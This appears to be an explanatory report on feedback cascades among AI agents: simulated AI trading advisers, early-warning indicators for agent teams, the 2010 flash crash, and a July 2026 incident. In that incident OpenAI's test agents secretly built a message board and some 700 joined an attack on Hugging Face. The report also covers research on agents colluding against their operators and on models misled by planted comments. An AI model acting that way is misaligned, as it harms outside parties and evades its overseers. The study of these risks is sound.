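Suppose an investor with $100 wants to keep at least $80, and so holds shares worth three times its wealth above $80. It starts with $60 in shares. If prices fall by 1%, its shares are worth $59.40 and its total wealth is $99.40. The rule now allows only 3 × $19.40 = $58.20 in shares, so the investor sells $1.20 worth.

Suppose also that sales worth 1% of the whole market lower prices by 5%, and that the investors who use this rule have wealth equal to 10% of the market. After a 1% fall they sell 0.12% of the market, which lowers prices by another 0.6%. The next round of sales lowers them by 0.36%, and so on. In Kohli's general formula, the loop gain κ is

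κ = share of the market under the rule × sales per dollar of wealth for each unit of price fall × price impact

and an initial fall grows to 1/(1 − κ) times its size. Here κ is 0.10 × 1.2 × 5 = 0.6.

| Wealth under the rule, as a share of the market | Loop gain κ | Total fall after an initial 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 2.5% |
| 15% | 0.9 | 10% |
| 20% | 1.2 | each round is larger than the last |

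The tipping point is one-sixth of the market. Above it, the selling stops only when these investors run out of shares, other buyers step in or trading halts.

This example assumes that price impact is proportional to sales. Kohli's main model instead uses the square-root law of market impact, under which four times as much selling lowers prices only twice as far. Each extra sale lowers prices less than the one before, so a cascade limits itself. Impact also rises with volatility, which makes the same investors more dangerous in a turbulent market.

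### The agentic wealth layer

Kohli's "agentic wealth layer" consists of AI agents that advise retail clients and trade for them. The simulation has several thousand agents, each standing for a client, and 20 large US stocks. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Every simulated day has four steps:

1. *Perceive.* An agent forms a view of each stock's likely return. The view combines a part common to all AI providers, a part specific to the agent's provider, a part specific to the client and an extrapolation of recent returns.
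2. *Allocate.* The agent tilts the client's long-term portfolio, of which 30% to 90% is in shares, towards the stocks it prefers. It updates this tilt only when the client talks to it. The chance of a conversation is 10% on a quiet day and higher after a big market move.
3. *Check risk.* Half the agents sell when their portfolio's measured volatility exceeds a target. Three in ten halve their client's exposure after a 15% loss from its peak.
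4. *Execute.* The agent trades at once, and the combined trades of all agents move prices.

Kohli took stock returns from 8,312 days of real data between 1990 and 2022 and reshuffled them in blocks to preserve crashes and turbulent periods. The providers' shares come from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%. But the fractions of agents that use each risk rule are assumptions, and the agents' share of the market is a scenario ranging from 1% to 15%. Kohli notes that large-scale data on such agents' trades do not yet exist.

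### A crowd that thinks like two investors

Shared models put a lower limit on how similar the agents' views are. Let h be the share of a view's variance that is specific to the client, c the share of the rest that all providers have in common, and H the probability that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. The average correlation between two agents' views is then

(1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H]

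With h = 0.4, c = 0.48 and H = 0.66, the correlation is 0.49. In a large population, the clients' average view therefore varies as much as the average view of about 2.0 independent investors (1 divided by the correlation), however many clients there are. If every client had a different provider, this number would rise only to 3.5, because the common part would remain.

The value of c comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), in which seven language models responded to 64 trading scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each model's answer that followed from the gap between price and true value, then compared what was left. Averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half of the remaining variance. More capable pairs of models agreed more, but pairs from the same company did not clearly do so. The limit depends heavily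 on c, and seven models are thin evidence for its value.

### Adoption and speed

Kohli's main measure is the tail loss, the five-day fall in the average stock price that the agents' own trading causes in the worst 1% of cases. It was 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. The trend is more reliable than the exact figures, since another set of runs at 5% gave 1.95%. But the trend is also nearly built into the simulation, because the square-root law implies that the tail loss will grow roughly with the square root of the agents' share of the market, as it did.

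Kohli found no tipping share within this range, but that result depends on how buyers behave under stress. With proportional price impact and risk rules for every agent, the tail loss rose from 3.1% at 5% adoption to 10.5% at 20%. When price impact could triple in turbulent markets, one of three simulated economies collapsed without limit at the ordinary 5% adoption. The model represents all other investors by a formula for price impact, so it cannot show whether they would buy or leave the market. Its selling pressure also fades by 5% a day, so most of these episodes are cascades that reverse rather than shifts to a second lasting state.

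Speed also mattered. Kohli compared the agents with an older type of automated adviser that uses the same views but reviews each client once a month, on staggered dates. The agents' tail loss was 1.5 to 1.9 times the older adviser's.

Ordinary market statistics barely changed between the simulations without agents and those where agents held 15% of the market. Yearly volatility rose from 19.5% to 19.7%. The lag-1 autocorrelation of returns, which should rise if recovery slows, fell from −0.06 to −0.09.

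Kohli also replayed seven historical downturns with agents holding 10% of the market, and the results suggest that fast crashes are the main danger. The agents deepened the fast 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, from a 39.7% fall to about 48%. They made the 2008 low 1.5 points shallower, because they sold early and had begun to buy again before prices reached bottom.

### Why concentration did not deepen market-wide falls

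The market did not crash harder with fewer AI providers, although that might be expected if the agents think like two investors. Among agents that acted strongly on their views, the tail loss at 5% adoption was 1.44% with a single provider and 2.05% with fully independent views.

Kohli's explanation is that views mostly move money from one stock to another. A shared view crowds clients into the same stocks but causes little net selling, whereas risk rules make agents sell across all their stocks at once. Under the square-root law, crowding can even reduce the effect of that selling on prices. Suppose risk rules cause one unit of selling in each of two stocks. Without crowding, each price falls by 1. If agents had already bought three units of the first stock and sold three of the second, the imbalances change from +3 and −3 to +2 and −4. The price effects change from +1.73 and −1.73 to +1.41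 and −2, so the average falls by only 0.29. With proportional impact, crowding does not reduce the fall, and in that version of the model the link between concentration and smaller losses was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The evidence that provider concentration drives crowding is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't drive market-wide falls. When agents acted more strongly on their views, extreme five-day moves in individual stocks, relative to the market, grew from 3.3% to 4.5%. Replacing today's providers with ten equal ones reduced those moves by only 1% to 5%, while making views more personal reduced them by 10% to 15%. Shared opinions cause the crowding, and most of what the agents share in this model is common to all providers.

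The result also depends on what the agents disagree about. If every model turned pessimistic about the whole market, that would cause market-wide selling too. Kohli tested something close to this by feeding agents false bad news for five days. When the news reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2%, however clients were divided among them. When it reached only one provider, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% if it served 10%. Diversity among providers therefore protects against one provider's failure, but not against an error they all make.

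### The fragility index

Supervisors can't see clients' portfolios or the settings of their risk rules, so Kohli built an index from quantities they could obtain:

fragility index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √s / (1 − κ)

Here s measures how much the agents' combined net trading varies from day to day, as a fraction of market volume. σ is the market's daily volatility, and Y is a standard estimate of price impact. The loop gain κ is estimated from how much agents sell after prices fall and how far their selling lowers prices. The index needs only totals, so trading platforms could add up their figures under encryption without revealing any client's trades.

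Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen settings, using the first half of each five-year run to forecast the tail loss in the second half. In the 80 economies held back for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in tail losses on a logarithmic scale, while the agents' market share explained 23% and provider concentration explained none. The average forecast error was 0.39 percentage points, which is large compared with the median tail loss of 0.87%.

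Leaving out the loop gain made no difference to the forecasts. Kohli expects it to matter only near the tipping share, which the square-root law prevents the market from reaching. The loop gain therefore has the least evidence behind it of any part of the index, although it is the part that should detect an approaching runaway. Each economy also kept the same settings throughout, so the test showed which markets were fragile but not whether the index would rise as a market became fragile.

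Kohli cautions that the conversion from index to losses depends on the model's law of price impact, that the impact estimate is uncertain, and that the conversion will need to be re-estimated once real data exist. Kohli also notes that the index covers only market-wide selling, so it would miss crowding in individual stocks.

### Remedies and their cost

Kohli tested each remedy in economies otherwise identical to the baseline, with agents holding 5% of the market. The cost column gives the change, in percentage points, in clients' yearly return after adjustment for risk and trading costs. The ± figures are 95% intervals.

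| Remedy | Change in tail loss | Change in clients' return |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% ± 5 | +0.03 ± 0.22 |
| More personal views | +6% ± 3 | +0.41 ± 0.13 |
| Strong random noise added to views | +12% ± 4 | −2.26 ± 0.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 | +0.40 ± 0.13 |
| Varied settings for risk rules | −52% ± 6 | −0.02 ± 0.28 |
| Cap on agents' trading after heavy flows | −35% ± 4 | 0.00 ± 0.21 |
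| The last three together | −63% ± 4 | +0.36 ± 0.34 |

The remedies that worked stopped agents from selling at the same moment. Remedies that made the agents' opinions more diverse either had no effect on the tail loss or made it slightly worse. The cap restricted trading on 15% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when Kohli combined it with the other two.

The best remedy depends on the risk rule. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the settings reduced the tail loss by 65%, because all the agents were reacting to the same market turbulence and slower selling wouldn't have changed that signal. When every agent instead cut its exposure after a loss, spreading out the trades worked better, reducing the tail loss by 34%. These cuts in exposure are large and sudden, and clients' different portfolios already stagger them.

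The combined remedy reduced the tail loss by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. In the same checks, its effect on clients ranged from a loss of 1 percentage point a year to a gain of 2.7, and none of the estimates was distinguishable from zero. Kohli therefore found no cost to clients but has not ruled one out.

### Language models as traders

Ross and colleagues put real language models into a simpler market with one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each model saw a noisy estimate of the true value and traded alongside "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. As models replaced noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely, so the models' similar behaviour helped while their information was good.

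The researchers then gave every agent eight comments each round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of only language models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with noise traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. This shows how much damage shared false information can do, but the comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment measures obedience as well as herding. It also did not directly test the link between capability and correlation claimed in the paper's title. The evidence for that link comes from the separate set of 64 scenarios.

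Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated something closer to a fire sale in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. They recorded how three recent models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google traded a single position, then simulated hundreds of agents that made decisions the same way. All three models sold everything after one fake headline, and with 400 agents the headline crashed the market in every run. In a separate test without an attacker, 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened a crash the size of the 2010 flash crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Here the tendency to sell came from measured decisions, but the size of the crash still depends on how many agents and buyers the simulation includes.

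Other experiments give conflicting results on whether language models herd when nobody misleads them. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), models priced an asset near its true value, produced only muted bubbles and varied less in strategy than people do. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the field, describes TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 agents in which optimism spread and inflated bubbles. The difference may depend partly on whether the agents could influence one another's beliefs directly.

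### What central banks and regulators have said

Official warnings have focused on shared models and data. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, warned that these could make trading more correlated and amplify market stress, as Investment Executive reported. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) gave a similar warning about agents that respond alike to the same triggers. Breeden added that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. In November, the Bank of England said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and the dynamics between them.

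The Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank have also begun testing language models as portfolio managers in an artificial market, in *Project Logos*. They plan to compare these agents with rule-based ones and identify what makes their behaviour correlated. The comparison could test Kohli's central assumption.

Real data are scarcer than simulations. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found that few collect information on AI-related market correlations. Some assess the risk from these correlations together with dependence on a few AI providers. If Kohli's model is right, supervisors can infer almost nothing about the risk of a market-wide sell-off from provider concentration, and would learn more by asking how many agents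 use the same risk rules and how fast they sell.

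## Early-warning indicators tried on AI agents

The operator of the ten buying agents could look for early signs of trouble in three ways. *Activity statistics* track the team's work, for example whether the variance or autocorrelation of its hourly correction counts is rising. *Structural indicators* come from a map of which agents depend on which, and show how many agents one agent's mistake could reach. *Probes* are deliberate disturbances, in which the operator puts a false price into the record, or into a copy of the whole team, and times how long the agents take to correct it.

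### Probing a copy

An operator can test how a team of AI agents responds to a disturbance by saving the team with its files and memories, starting a hundred copies, putting the same false price into each, and deleting the copies afterwards. Ecologists cannot copy a lake, and a disturbance big enough to measure might tip it. Proverbio and colleagues point out a similar problem with bees, since every reliable way to measure a single bee's health kills the bee.

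An operator can test many copies at once instead of collecting a long record. If the return rate r, the speed at which the team recovers, falls from 1 to 0.5, the share of copies that still hold the false price after one round rises from 37% to 61%. With 100 copies in each test, that difference is about 3.5 standard errors, so the operator would almost certainly notice it. Each test takes only one round because the copies run side by side. An observer who only watched the live team would need about 200 measurements before the change and 200 after it.

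*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) defines a score for such tests, here slightly simplified:

recovery = 1 − (distance from the normal state now) / (distance just after the disturbance)

If an agent that should quote $14 is misled into quoting $40 and then moves to $20, its error has fallen from $26 to $6, a recovery of 1 − 6/26, or 77%. This definition of recovery allows the tester to send corrective prompts between measurements. A test for critical slowing down would have to leave the agents alone, because it measures how fast they recover without help.

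A copy of the team also leaves out its suppliers, its customers and other companies' agents. The agents might act differently if they notice they are being tested. The tester must also keep the team's usual communication channels open. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of language-model agents depended heavily on being able to exchange messages, and they coped worse with disruption than groups of people did.

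### Maps of who depends on whom

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a map with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. When one agent fails a check, the risk score of every agent downstream goes up. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) want such maps to see how far the damage from a failed or hijacked agent could spread.

The scoring in *Recursive Governance* requires a map without loops, but loops allow an error to sustain itself. The spectral threshold covers loops but also requires measured rates of copying and correction. Counting links can't replace those measurements, because links carry corrections as well as errors. *ResMAS* (2026) found that teams of language-model agents generally tolerated errors better when they had more agents and more links. A map changes only when someone rearranges the team, so it can show where a cascade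 would spread but not whether one is about to start.

### A town of 25 agents

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, looked for tipping points in a simulated town called CIVA. Its 25 residents run on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and share the output of three factories. Each resident uses about one unit of resources a day and drops out of the town when it has none left. Residents can work, look for a better factory, give resources away, attack one another, or raise new residents.

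The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove one value at a time, from a standard psychological list of ten, and varied the share of residents that received the prompt. The town's average population changed abruptly when about 25% of residents had benevolence removed, and when about 75% were told to value power. These figures are rough because the researchers tried only five shares (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%), and a steep but smooth change would look much the same.

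To measure how close a town was to collapse, Zhang and colleagues started towns with between 3 and 33 residents and worked out how the population tended to change from each size. The population has a stable level and a lower, unstable level, below which it tends to keep shrinking. The gap between the two is roughly the number of residents a town can lose before that happens. An appendix also reports the lag-1 autocorrelation of the population. In the altered towns, half of the residents had the prompt.

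| Town | Gap between stable and unstable level | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Without benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Without power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Without tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

The gap works as a probe because a town that starts with six residents shows what happens after a heavy loss of residents. The autocorrelation is a statistic of the town's activity. The two measures rank the four towns in the same order, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. This is the best sign so far that slowing down accompanies fragility in a population of language-model agents.

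This result doesn't show which town will collapse or when, because the autocorrelations come only from runs that did not collapse and are pooled by type of town. Nothing was pushing a town towards a tipping point during a run, since the values stayed fixed from the first day. A forecaster would have to follow one town, raise an alarm before it collapsed, and count false alarms in towns that survived.

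One town also provides far less data than a pool of 5,320 pairs of days. After 50 days, the standard error of the town's autocorrelation would be about 0.024, three times the difference between 0.985 and 0.993. Detecting that difference in one town would take roughly 1,900 days.

The autocorrelation figures may not measure recovery from disturbances. If disturbances faded at a steady rate, an autocorrelation of 0.958 after one day would still be 0.68 after nine, but in the town without tradition it was negative after eight to ten days. Some of the autocorrelation probably comes from small towns growing towards their resting level.

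### A direct test on AI agents

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, tested the standard signals on events during a run. In most runs, twelve agents on Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, met in random pairs and decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. The prompt rewarded them for matching their partner. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with attackers that always chose "dismiss". They counted a population as captured once at least 75% of its honest agents had dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row.

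The analysis covered 84 runs, with 18 captures. Magistrali and Shani measured variance and autocorrelation over windows of six rounds. Each scored about 0.58 at distinguishing the rounds before a capture from other rounds, on the scale used for the beehives, where 0.5 is chance. With the threshold set so that at most 10% of ordinary windows triggered a false alarm, variance gave advance warning of one of the 18 captures, about what chance would produce. They did this analysis after the experiment and describe it as exploratory.

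Theory gave little reason to expect an early-warning signal here. The attackers arrived all at once, so there was no slow approach to a tipping point. The population also probably had only one stable state, because the fitted loop gain was at most 0.90, though the uncertainty reaches slightly above 1. The attack raised the usual level of dismissals, and a capture was a random swing above the 75% line. The indicators' failure is therefore weak evidence about how they would perform during a slow approach to a real tipping point, but this case does show that a population of agents can go badly wrong without one.

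There may also be little time to respond to a warning. With 24 attackers among 48 agents, the median capture was complete by the eighth round of the attack, so the run of dismissals had begun in the sixth, just as the first six-round window filled up. Agents that act every few seconds produce hundreds of measurements an hour, so researchers avoid the ecologist's problem of waiting years for data. But a cascade that is over in eight rounds allows only eight measurements, however fast the rounds are. If a round takes a minute, a person has a few minutes to understand the alarm and respond.

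Measuring how agents respond to one another worked much better. During the quiet first phase, Magistrali and Shani recorded how often agents dismissed the alert after seeing zero to five dismissals in their last five meetings. Before the attacks, they used this curve to forecast that honest agents would choose "dismiss" 60%, 65% and 68% of the time with two, four and five attackers. The actual rates were 61%, 66% and 68%. Forecasts for other attacks, on populations of up to 48 agents, were at most about 3 points too high. In a later check on a different alert, the same method underestimated the rate under attack by 7 to 11 points. The method forecasts how large an attack's effect will be, but not when a capture will happen.

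In the same study, researchers tested recovery by introducing six attackers for either 5 or 30 rounds and then replacing them with honest agents. Average dismissals returned to 53% in both cases, close to their starting level. The planned method for timing recovery needed at least three successive rounds above the normal level, and recovery was too quick for that. The test therefore showed that the population recovers but gave no return rate to track over time.

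### A month spent predicting failures

The independent developer JEONSEWON described one of the more careful tests of activity statistics in *I spent a month trying to predict multi-agent AI failures. It failed*. JEONSEWON fixed the signals, the data and the pass mark before looking at any results. One signal looked for loops in the messages between agents. The other measured how quickly new steps stopped adding information, on the theory that a team about to fail repeats itself. The pass mark was 0.80 on the same scale.

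The result was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The signal mainly measured the length of a run, because it used the highest value reached and a longer run has more chances to reach a high one. JEONSEWON replaced the highest value with the average, which removed most of that effect, and the score fell to 0.42. Successful runs showed more of the supposed warning sign than failed ones. A team stops producing new information both when it is finishing its work and when it is stuck, so the signal could not separate the two cases. The hive sensors had a similar problem when autumn cooled both healthy and dying colonies.

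The data were also poor, because a language model had labelled the runs as successes or failures, and it disagreed with human labels about a third of the time. If a third of the labels were wrong at random, in equal numbers of successes and failures, a signal that would score 0.80 with correct labels would have scored about 0.60. The test was therefore nearly impossible to pass, though a good signal should still have scored above 0.46. The loop signal went largely untested, because only one of the seven software frameworks recorded the sender and recipient of each message.

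In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents that an early-stage AI system was auditing, and ran the system 220 times. Here too, activity statistics did not distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones, because the system's existing faults hid the difference. A structural check found a broken connection between two stages in every run. An operator may need to repair such faults before error statistics become useful.

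### Claims about collapse, collusion and machine-speed forecasts

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, claim that many systems that feed on their own output collapse without statistical warning. In their model, a system chooses among options, such as words. At each step, the model raises every option's probability to the power α and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favours popular options if α is above 1. It then replaces a share β of the result with an even spread across all options. They prove that an even spread is stable only while α is below 1/(1 − β). They argue that variance and autocorrelation stay finite right up to this threshold, and that past it diversity drops suddenly and is hard to restore.

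The claim about warnings conflicts with the paper's own proof. A small deviation from the even spread is multiplied by (1 − β)α at each step. This factor is the loop gain, and it is also the lag-1 autocorrelation of an option's share once the model includes small random disturbances. With β = 0.1, it is 0.72 at α = 0.8 and 0.99 at α = 1.1, and it reaches 1 at the threshold. Tracking the options' shares should therefore reveal that recovery from small deviations is slowing. A sudden drop doesn't rule this out, since the yeast populations also collapsed abruptly. A more serious concern is that both the diverse and the collapsed state are stable just below the threshold, so a random shock could cause an early collapse. The experiments retrained a small model with a 50-word vocabulary on its own output and did not involve interacting agents.

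In *Critical Mass*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Jenkins derives thresholds of population size, network density and communication bandwidth above which collusion (secret cooperation between agents against their operator's wishes) sustains itself. Jenkins also derives a reproduction number for hijacked agents. The proposed detector measures how much one agent's past behaviour helps predict another's, then tries to distinguish collusion from ordinary teamwork. This is hard because honest agents that share a task are also predictable from one another. Jenkins reports that simulations agree with the theory, but an operator would still need to know how often the detector wrongly flags honest teams in real use.

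In *Resilient and Adaptive Autonomy Using Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Schaff (2026) argues that warnings often require a response at machine speed. Schaff's toolkit, Tip-it, learns a model of a system while it runs, forecasts the next few steps and looks for signs of instability. Its most successful method feeds recent measurements through a fixed network and trains only the last layer, which is fast enough to do while the system is running. Schaff reports successful forecasts for a simple physical system and a simulated power grid, but no false-alarm rates. The paper's AI agents appear in a separate demonstration, in which a camera, a laser sensor and robots cooperate to intercept a target, and Tip-it did not forecast the agents' behaviour.

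### Why most alarms would be false

In the earlier example of collapsing fish populations, a weak signal gave mostly false alarms. Even a very good signal gives mostly false alarms if failures are rare enough. Suppose 1% of periods precede a failure, and an alarm goes off in 90% of those periods and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 periods, 100 precede a failure, and the alarm goes off in 90 of them. It also goes off in 495 of the other 9,900, so only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are true. If a period lasts an hour, the operator gets more than one false alarm a day on average.

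The same alarm would look excellent in a typical experiment, where failures are common. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) monitored a three-agent team on 165 test questions, and 67 runs failed or stopped without an answer. At that 41% failure rate, about 92% of the alarms would be true. That figure reflects the test set's failure rate as much as the alarm's accuracy, so a developer who reported it alone would leave out information needed to judge the alarm.

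For half of the alarms to be true at the 1% failure rate, false alarms would have to fall from 5% of quiet periods to 0.9%. Another option is to check each alarm by running a probe on a copy of the team. If the probe had the same error rates as the alarm, 81 true alarms and about 25 false ones would remain, so 77% would be true. This assumes that the probe's errors are unrelated to the alarm's and that there is time to run the probe.

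### What a fair test would record in advance

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question which live signals best predict an agent's failure. A test that could answer this for one kind of system would first define what counts as a failure, which quantity to measure and where to set the alarm. The right quantity may differ from one event to the next. *Where does the criticality live* (2026) examined seven cascades of forced selling in cryptocurrency markets. Variance rose in essentially all of them, whatever the type of crash, but the quantity whose autocorrelation rose varied between cascades.

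An early-warning indicator may use only information available to an observer at the time. *Dream2Discern* (2026) states this rule for teams of agents. At each step, the predictor sees the task and the record so far, but not how the run ends or how long it will last. This guards against signals with a hidden dependence on the run's final length.

*Lead time* is the interval between the alarm and the failure. The experimenter should decide beforehand how much lead time the planned response requires. Software that pauses the agents may need one round, but a person who has to read the logs may need half an hour. An alarm that gives less than the required lead time should count as a miss.

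The false-alarm rate has to be measured on runs that don't fail, including runs where conditions change without causing a tipping point and runs that slow down because the work is nearly finished. Estimating a 5% false-alarm rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 450 independent quiet periods. Measuring the detection rate also takes a large sample, since one success in 18 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 27%. Samples this large are practical to collect with AI agents.

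The test also needs a *simple baseline* to compare with autocorrelation. For the hives this was average temperature, and for the buying team it would be a count of wrong prices. If that count gives the same warning an hour earlier, the operator doesn't need the autocorrelation. Another possible baseline is a model that reads the agents' work. *AgentForesight* (2026) trained one to follow a team and decide at each step whether to let it continue or raise an alarm.

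## Cascades observed in running systems

Researchers can't rerun a stock market with one trader removed, so they have to explain cascades in running systems by working backwards from the records. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 both left unusually detailed records.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By 2 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares had already lost 161 points, about 1.5%, amid worries about Greece's finances and an election in Britain, according to a chronology from the SEC, which regulates US share trading. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures, jointly investigated the crash that followed. Their final findings, which the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates to 30 September 2010, centre on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share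 index.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, which had been buying, sell about 2,000 contracts, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
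| 2:45:28 | An automatic rule at the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then climbs |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund company was selling contracts to protect shares it already owned. Its algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reported. That rule works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. On 6 May, much of the volume came from high-frequency programs, which hold contracts for seconds or minutes and were trading the same ones back and forth. The investigators called this a "hot potato" effect.

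The two kinds of program formed a loop. Suppose each contract the algorithm sells leads to m contracts of trading within a minute, as other programs pass it on. The algorithm then sells 0.09 × m more contracts in the next minute. The loop gain is therefore 0.09 × m, which exceeds 1 when m is more than about 11. The investigators described the loop but did not quantify its gain.

The fall then spread to shares as traders bought cheap futures and sold matching shares at the same time. *Crash Cart*, by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), describes disruption across many venues within minutes. Many automated share traders paused after the sudden fall, which left very few genuine offers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% above or below the shares' values moments before, some at a penny or less and some at $100,000.

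### What caused the crash

According to the official findings, the large sale was the trigger, and the trading volumes support this. Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term investors sold about 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000. The fund's program accounted for 35,000 of the contracts sold. Without it, if everyone else had behaved the same, these investors would have bought slightly more contracts than they sold.

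CME Group, which runs the exchange, objected that the fund's orders were less than 9% of trading while the program ran, and that over half of them were filled while prices were rising. The timing supports this objection. The program sold 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, as prices fell, and the remaining 40,000 in the next six minutes, as they recovered. That is about 2,700 a minute during the fall and 6,700 a minute during the recovery. The sale can't have been enough to cause a crash by itself, and the number of willing buyers at that moment must have mattered at least as much.

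Timing also limits what some of the other explanations can account for. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to make other traders expect a fall. He pleaded guilty the next year. The program that placed these orders had stopped by about 2:40, so it may have weakened the market beforehand but took no part in the steepest fall. Late data may also have worsened the fall. ForexLive (2010) reported that for more than five minutes from 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more. Futures had already been falling sharply for three minutes when the delays began.

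The role of high-frequency traders is the hardest to assess. In a 2017 analysis of the E-mini records, Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders did not change their behaviour when prices fell. If so, their programs did not malfunction but traded as they had on calm days, and they made this fall worse because there was a large, price-insensitive seller and few buyers. Chilton concluded that there was no single culprit.

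Prices began to recover almost immediately after the five-second pause, which interrupted the loop without removing the seller. This fits the feedback explanation well, but prices might have been about to recover anyway, and a single case can't rule that out.

### The dispute over order imbalance

In 2011 Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara claimed that a measure called VPIN had given warning hours before. VPIN divides trading into buckets of equal volume and estimates how much of each bucket came from eager buyers and how much from eager sellers:

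VPIN = average of |buying − selling| / volume, over the last 50 buckets

A bucket with 70% buying and 30% selling counts as 0.4. When orders run mostly one way, the firms that take the other side lose money and may withdraw, so a high value should mean the market is fragile. These authors calculate that VPIN was in the top 10% of its historical range by 11:55 a.m., in the top 5% by 1:08 p.m. and at a record high by 2:30, two minutes before the large sale began.

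Andersen and Bondarenko re-examined the measure in 2014 and found that it reached its record high only after the crash. They also found that it predicted volatility poorly, and that what predictive power it had came mainly from rising mechanically when trading is heavy. Their results differ from the original ones partly because the original method infers who was buying and who was selling from price changes. When Andersen and Bondarenko classified individual trades more accurately, the measure behaved in almost the opposite way.

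Even if the original figures are right, the morning readings would have been a poor alarm, because a measure is by definition in the top tenth of its readings a tenth of the time. Only the disputed record high at 2:30 would have stood out.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplies agents with software. OpenAI described what followed in a technical report. Staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and of Redwood Research also spent six days at the company and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had access to more than 70,000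 messages and files and to transcripts from about 1,300 agents, including the agents' private reasoning.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking others for a missing file, and a message board develops |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a board, and on-call responders advise that the tests need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July | Agents' heavy use makes the service unavailable, and OpenAI replaces it, which erases the messages |
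| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent that considers its task impossible asks for help on a new board |
| 9 July, about 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 9 July, about 05:00 | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 10 and 11 July | OpenAI launches more agents, and many of them join |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | An agent first obtains internal data from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets |
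| 11 July, about 16:00 | Most messages on the board concern the attack |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out those that remain |

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of them ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, this is the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified. OpenAI dates the first entry on the July board to 16:01, seven hours before the time given by Wijk and colleagues. The founding agent made test entries for about seven hours before it wrote a message meant for others, which probably explains the difference.

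Agents soon took on different roles. On the morning of 9 July the founder handed its notes to an agent with the same task and a much larger budget for it. This successor became the main coordinator, and during its active periods it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point done work that traced back to it. Other agents ran particular projects or recruited volunteers. On 11 July new coordinators took charge of the attack.

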